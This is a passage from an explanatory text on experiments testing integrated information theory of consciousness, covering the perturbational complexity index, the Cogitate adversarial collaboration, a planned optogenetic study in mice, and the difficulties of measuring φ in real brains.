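The perturbational complexity index (PCI) comes closer to what IIT is about, because researchers measure it by disturbing the brain and seeing what the disturbance causes. They use transcranial magnetic stimulation, sending a brief pulse into the cortex from a magnetic coil held against the head. They record the response with EEG and estimate which parts of the cortex became active at each moment. The results go into a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each site and a column for each moment. The researchers then use a compression program, like those that shrink computer files, to measure how briefly the table can be described.

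Here are three made-up responses at three sites over six moments.

| Response | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | How well it compresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 011000 | 000000 | 000000 | Well, because two of the rows are empty |
| Widespread but uniform | 011010 | 011010 | 011010 | Well, because every row is the same |
| Widespread and varied | 011010 | 100110 | 001101 | Badly, because the rows differ |

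Only the third response gets a high PCI. A high score requires many sites to respond, which suggests integration, and requires their responses to differ, which suggests that the system can take on many states. According to Barrett and colleagues, the response in deep sleep and under anaesthesia stays near the coil and looks much the same at every electrode. In people who are awake, it spreads further and varies more.

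In the main validation study, published in 2016, Silvia Casarotto and her colleagues began with 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, some of them only after waking. The conscious group included people who had been dreaming or had taken ketamine, which can leave people unresponsive but with vivid experiences. A cutoff of 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. The researchers had chosen the cutoff to fit these data, so the perfect score slightly overstates its accuracy.

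They then applied the same cutoff to patients who couldn't communicate. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some behavioural signs of awareness, 36 (95%) scored above it. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show no such signs. These nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, but the researchers had no independent way to check.

PCI is valuable in hospitals for this reason, and it is the best experimental result that IIT has inspired. But it is compatible with other theories too. A workspace that broadcasts specific information across the brain should also produce a widespread and varied response. Recurrent processing theorists can say that the pulse spreads well when the brain's feedback loops are working. Barrett and colleagues agree that the results arguably fit global workspace theory.

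PCI doesn't test whether loops are necessary. A pulse sent into the first layer of a large feedforward network with varied connections could set off a widespread, complicated response in the later layers, giving a high PCI even though φ was zero. All human brains have loops, so a high PCI in people doesn't show whether the loops or the complicated response matters more for consciousness.

### The Cogitate experiment

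Few experiments have directly tested theories of consciousness against each other. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review of experiments that related their results to such theories. Only 7% tested more than one theory, and only 15% challenged a theory instead of supporting it.

Cogitate is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reported the collaboration's first results. Tononi and Koch represented IIT and Dehaene represented global workspace theory, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

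The 256 participants looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, turned left, right or forwards. Each picture appeared alone for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for two targets and could ignore the other pictures. All the pictures were easy to see, and a surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people were conscious even of the ones they could ignore. The researchers scanned blood flow in the brains of 120 participants (fMRI) and measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102 (MEG). The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

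IIT's defenders expected the contents of experience to depend on the back of the cortex, where they think the main complex probably lies. Workspace theorists expected the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to play a necessary part.

| Prediction | IIT | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | In the back of the cortex, and adding the front shouldn't help. Confirmed | Also in the prefrontal cortex. Confirmed for a picture's category, mostly not for its orientation |
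| How long it lasts | As long as the picture. Confirmed for category, not for orientation | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears. Only the first occurred |
| Which areas synchronise | Areas within the back of the cortex, for as long as the picture lasts. Not confirmed | The prefrontal and visual areas, briefly. Not confirmed on the agreed measure, but confirmed on another |

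For the first prediction, the researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object. Chance accuracy was 50%. With the implanted electrodes, the program was right more than 95% of the time using the back of the cortex and about 70% using the prefrontal cortex. It could also use activity at the back to tell which way a face was turned, with about 95% accuracy. It could not do this using prefrontal activity recorded by the implanted electrodes or fMRI. With prefrontal activity recorded by MEG, its accuracy was 35%, barely above the 33% expected by chance, and some of that signal may have leaked from the back of the brain.

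People plainly saw which way the faces were turned, so the electrodes' failure to pick up that information in the prefrontal cortex is a problem for the claim that everything we experience gets broadcast through that region. A workspace theorist might answer that a few scattered neurons carry the information and the electrodes missed them. That is possible, but the same electrodes did pick up the difference between faces and objects.

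IIT's success here supports the theory less than it seems to. The two sides had agreed in advance that this prediction wasn't critical for IIT, because the theory concerns a system's causal power over itself, not what an outside observer can work out from its activity. Recurrent processing theorists would also expect this information in the visual cortex.

Global workspace theory did worst on the second prediction. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded in the predicted way both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, though 99 responded to its appearance without favouring any category. The method could detect such a response, because it found one at 10 electrodes in visual areas. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active the whole time the picture was on the screen. That was enough for IIT to pass, but only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded most to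 faces stayed active that long. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although people could see the face for longer.

The third prediction is the most distinctive to IIT. IIT's proponents reasoned that if an experience depends on how brain areas act on one another, then areas that recognise faces or objects should stay synchronised with V1 and its neighbour V2 for as long as the person sees the picture. The researchers found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than predicted, and most of it reflected the brain's initial reaction to the picture. They call this the most direct challenge to IIT.

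The evidence was limited, however, with only 12 implanted electrodes in V1 or V2 and 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT's proponents also object that the agreed plan called for electrodes that stayed active throughout, while the final analysis included some that were active only part of the time. Ferrante and colleagues say they got similar results with a stricter selection. The failure is a setback for the prediction, but it is weak evidence that the areas weren't affecting each other, because two areas can interact without oscillating in step. Synchrony wouldn't have proved that they were interacting either, since a third area could have been driving them both.

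### Who gets credit for a success

Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who has his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the study for *Nature*. Zimmer reports that Lau thought the team hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction, and that he doubted the project tested the theories in a meaningful way. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* interprets the results as more informative about the measurements than about the theories, partly because several theories share the predictions that Cogitate tested.

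Ferrante and colleagues tested proposals about where and how the human brain implements each theory's core. They acknowledge that they didn't test either core itself. If such a proposal fails, supporters can replace it and keep the core. Nobody calculated φ, and no result would have shown that consciousness isn't integrated information.

Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, warns that this can lead to a "one-way evidential ratchet", in which supporters credit the whole theory when a prediction succeeds but blame the electrodes, the frequency band or the choice of brain area when it fails. Chis-Ciure proposes that a success should count in favour of a claim only if the matching failure would have counted against it. Researchers would write down beforehand which claims each possible result would count for and against.

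By this rule, sustained synchrony in the visual cortex would have supported IIT's proposal about the cortex, but not its claim that consciousness is identical to integrated information. The rule also applies to the cerebellum. If defenders of IIT would respond to a highly integrated cerebellum by accepting that it has a separate consciousness, they can't also treat a poorly integrated cerebellum as strong support for the theory.

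Chis-Ciure doesn't object to revising a theory after a failure, as long as there is separate support for the new version. Global workspace theory has already changed. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up in which they plan to record from individual neurons in macaques and mice. Under their protocol, workspace theory now predicts a burst of activity when a picture disappears only if the subject notices the disappearance. It also predicts that the workspace will keep its contents active for as long as the subject is conscious of them, whereas in Cogitate it predicted that the contents would go silent between bursts.

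The new version fits more easily with ordinary experience, since a picture doesn't seem to disappear while we look at it. But it makes the timing test less decisive, because both theories can now pass if activity in the sensory areas lasts as long as the stimulus and the frontal and parietal areas respond strongly when it starts.

The researchers will also interfere with the prefrontal cortex, by stimulating it in macaques and silencing it in mice. They will check whether they can still tell from activity further back in the brain which stimulus the animal is seeing or hearing. IIT passes if they can do so better than chance. Workspace theory passes if the interference changes their accuracy in the macaques and lowers it in the mice. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in the mice and changed by a similar amount in the macaques, both theories would pass. The experiment will separate them only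 if the interference barely changes accuracy or reduces it to about chance.

### Silencing neurons that are already silent

IIT, unlike nearly every other theory, implies that preventing a silent neuron from firing should change what a person sees, even though the neuron wasn't going to fire anyway. This follows from IIT's claim that unused causal power contributes to experience.

*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to test this in mice, because researchers can't control individual patches of neurons precisely enough in people. The experiment is part of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration that compares IIT with two theories based on prediction (University of Amsterdam, *INTREPID*). According to neurorepresentationalism, led by Cyriel Pennartz, experience is the brain's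 best model of its surroundings. Active inference, led by Karl Friston, gives a larger role to choosing actions that reduce uncertainty.

A mouse will see two striped patches, one on each side, and lick left or right depending on where the midpoint between them falls. If one patch is 40 degrees to the left and the other 60 degrees to the right, the midpoint is 10 degrees to the right, so the mouse should lick right. The mouse has to compare the two positions to solve the task.

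On some trials, the researchers will shine light on V1 in the left half of the brain, which handles the right side of the visual field. The mice will carry a protein that stops their neurons from firing when light hits it. The light will cover only the parts of V1 that don't respond to the patches, and will stay about a quarter of a millimetre away from the parts that do. The light has to act within the first 200 milliseconds, before activity related to the mouse's response spreads through the visual cortex.

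The theories differ about what should happen at different levels of background activity.

| Activity in the neurons to be silenced | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | The mouse can't place the patch on the right | No change | No change |
| Some, but too weak to affect other areas | The same | No change | Perhaps a change in speed or accuracy |
| Enough to affect other areas | The same | The mouse can't place the patch on the right | A change in speed or accuracy |

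The experiment in the top row matters most. If silencing inactive neurons made half of a mouse's visual space unusable, theories that depend only on brain activity would have great difficulty explaining it. Most functionalists would be as surprised by that result as Pennartz and Friston.

How to interpret the result depends heavily on whether the neurons are really inactive. In pilot recordings from two mice, the researchers varied the screen's background and found that with a grey screen, activity in V1 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the analysis covered only 137 neurons in V1, and a small sample can easily miss weak activity. If a few of the silenced neurons would otherwise have fired, the mouse's mistakes might come from the lost spikes. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the effect was just as large when there was less activity to lose.

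IIT's defenders could also dispute a negative result by arguing that the higher visual areas kept the mouse's sense of space intact. According to the protocol, researchers would ideally silence all the inactive neurons in both V1 and those higher areas, but the experiment will affect only V1. The mouse can report only by licking, so even a positive result would show that it had lost the use of the information, which isn't quite the same as losing an experience. Still, no other experiment described here comes so close to testing whether causal structure matters apart from activity. The published protocol reports only the pilot recordings.

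### Why nobody has measured φ in a brain

None of these experiments measured φ, and none could have with the present formulas. Barrett and colleagues argue that more computing power alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the formulas don't specify a single value of φ for a real brain.

Suppose a neuron fires only if it has been silent for the last two steps, and we know that it is silent now. It will fire next if it was also silent one step earlier, but not if it fired then. To calculate φ, we need the probability that it fires next given only its present state. This could be anything from 0 to 1 depending on what we assume about the past, so different assumptions give different values of φ.

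We could give the model an extra unit that stores the neuron's previous state. But IIT requires us to compare every scale of description, and at many scales, such as groups of neurons over tens of milliseconds, the present state will leave out relevant information about the past. Barrett and a colleague tried giving every possible history the same probability, but for some systems the result did not converge as they included more of the past.

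The formulas also treat all of a system's states as equally likely to begin with. That makes sense for a unit that is on or off, but not for a continuous quantity with no exact upper or lower limit, such as a neuron's voltage, because probability can't be spread evenly over an unlimited range.

Barrett and colleagues object when researchers say they have approximated Φ in brain data. Newton's laws approximate a rocket's path because physicists can calculate how far the answer might be from the one Einstein's theory gives. Nobody can calculate this error for Φ in a brain, so PCI and similar measures are only proxies, which give a rough idea of Φ but aren't linked to it by any formula. They reflect at most two of IIT's six properties of experience, and in simple models, different proxies often move in opposite directions when researchers change the same setting.

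This weakens the experimental case for strong IIT more than the case for weak IIT, because someone who says that consciousness is identical to a quantity in IIT needs that quantity to exist. A doctor can use PCI because it matches people's reports, whether or not it is related to φ. Doerig and colleagues' ban on brain measurements wouldn't apply to a measure that researchers had checked against those reports.

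### Hidden units and sudden jumps

Even where φ is well defined, an experiment may fail to reveal it. He and colleagues show this with their network of four noisy XOR gates, which matched a feedforward chain in behaviour. Suppose we can set the starting states of all four gates but can record only three of them one step later. The fourth gate's reliability does not affect the other three in a single step, so we cannot infer it from the recordings.

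But the fourth gate's reliability greatly affects φ. If its output is a coin flip, the other gates can't affect it, and the network's φ is zero. If it is as reliable as the others, which in this example give the right output about 82% of the time, φ is 1.13 ibits. The same recordings fit both cases. He and colleagues prove that an honest 95% confidence interval for φ must be at least 1.02 ibits wide on average, however many trials we run. So missing one unit out of four leaves φ almost undetermined. In Cogitate's analysis of how long activity lasted, the implanted electrodes covered about 1,300 sites in 31 patients, though each patient has billions of neurons.

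Longer recordings help only partly. In networks of XOR gates with several hidden units, He and colleagues found that even an endless recording of the other units can leave about a third of φ undetermined. Setting one of the hidden units directly provides the missing information, which is another reason to prefer stimulation to passive recording.

The other difficulty arises because the number used to choose the weakest cut isn't the number reported, which Aaronson criticised in the 2004 measure. Here is an example with invented numbers.

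| | Connections cut | Total loss | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 1, before | 3 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Cut 2, before | 9 | 0.909 | 0.101 |
| Cut 1, after a tiny change | 3 | 0.306 | 0.102 |
| Cut 2, after a tiny change | 9 | 0.909 | 0.101 |

Before the change, the first cut has the lower loss per connection, so φ is 0.300. Afterwards, the second cut has the lower loss, so φ rises to 0.909, although nothing in the network has changed by more than 2%.

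Such jumps are common. He and colleagues searched around the states of 400 random networks and found 849 jumps, nearly all of which changed φ by 25% to 100%. In the network of XOR gates, φ is 1.13 ibits when all four gates are equally reliable, and drops to 0.33 if one gate becomes less reliable by any amount. To measure φ close to a jump, an experimenter has to work out which side of it the network is on. Halving the distance to the jump roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

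Some details make this result less damaging to IIT. When φ dropped from 1.13 to 0.33, the full structure of causes and effects, which IIT identifies with the experience, changed by only 0.02%, and the same set of units remained the complex. So the network's experience wouldn't change abruptly, even though φ did. Experimenters can also often show that φ is above some value without knowing exactly what it is. With about 65,000 observations of the network near the drop, He and colleagues could always establish that φ was above 0.31. A φ above zero is enough to show that a network is integrated, but finding the borders of a complex requires comparing the φ of overlapping sets.

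### Goodale and Owen's case against grand theories

In October 2026 the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argued in *Neuron* that researchers should spend less effort on grand theories of consciousness. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports their conclusion that these theories have not proved their worth. Goodale and Owen complain that the theories can be made to fit almost any result, because negative findings are treated as "implementation problems" and predictions "quietly evolve". They point out that both theories survived Cogitate largely intact, although the data challenged predictions from both sides.

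Their main example of a better approach is Owen's own research. Twenty years earlier, his team had scanned a woman in a vegetative state while telling her to picture a game of tennis or a tour of her house. Her brain activity matched that of healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions. Some later patients used the same tasks to answer yes-or-no questions. Owen and Goodale say no grand theory predicted these findings. The research came from a practical question about whether scans could reveal awareness that bedside tests missed.

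They are right about how supporters of the theories responded to Cogitate, and their complaint resembles Chis-Ciure's. But careful experiments without a theory also have limits. Owen's method works because a patient who follows instructions is, in effect, giving a report. It can't detect consciousness in a patient who doesn't understand the instructions, and it can't settle whether people experience the surfaces they miss during the attentional blink.

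In Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness*, Anil Seth is more hopeful about projects like Cogitate. He thinks the theories' main proponents are unlikely to change their minds whatever the outcome, but he recalls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that an adversarial collaboration can succeed by changing the minds of everyone else.

Theories have also led to experiments that researchers would otherwise have had little reason to try. Barrett and colleagues, who are themselves critical of IIT, find it hard to imagine that anyone would have developed PCI without some version of the theory. IIT also gives researchers a reason to silence neurons that are already inactive, which would otherwise seem pointless.
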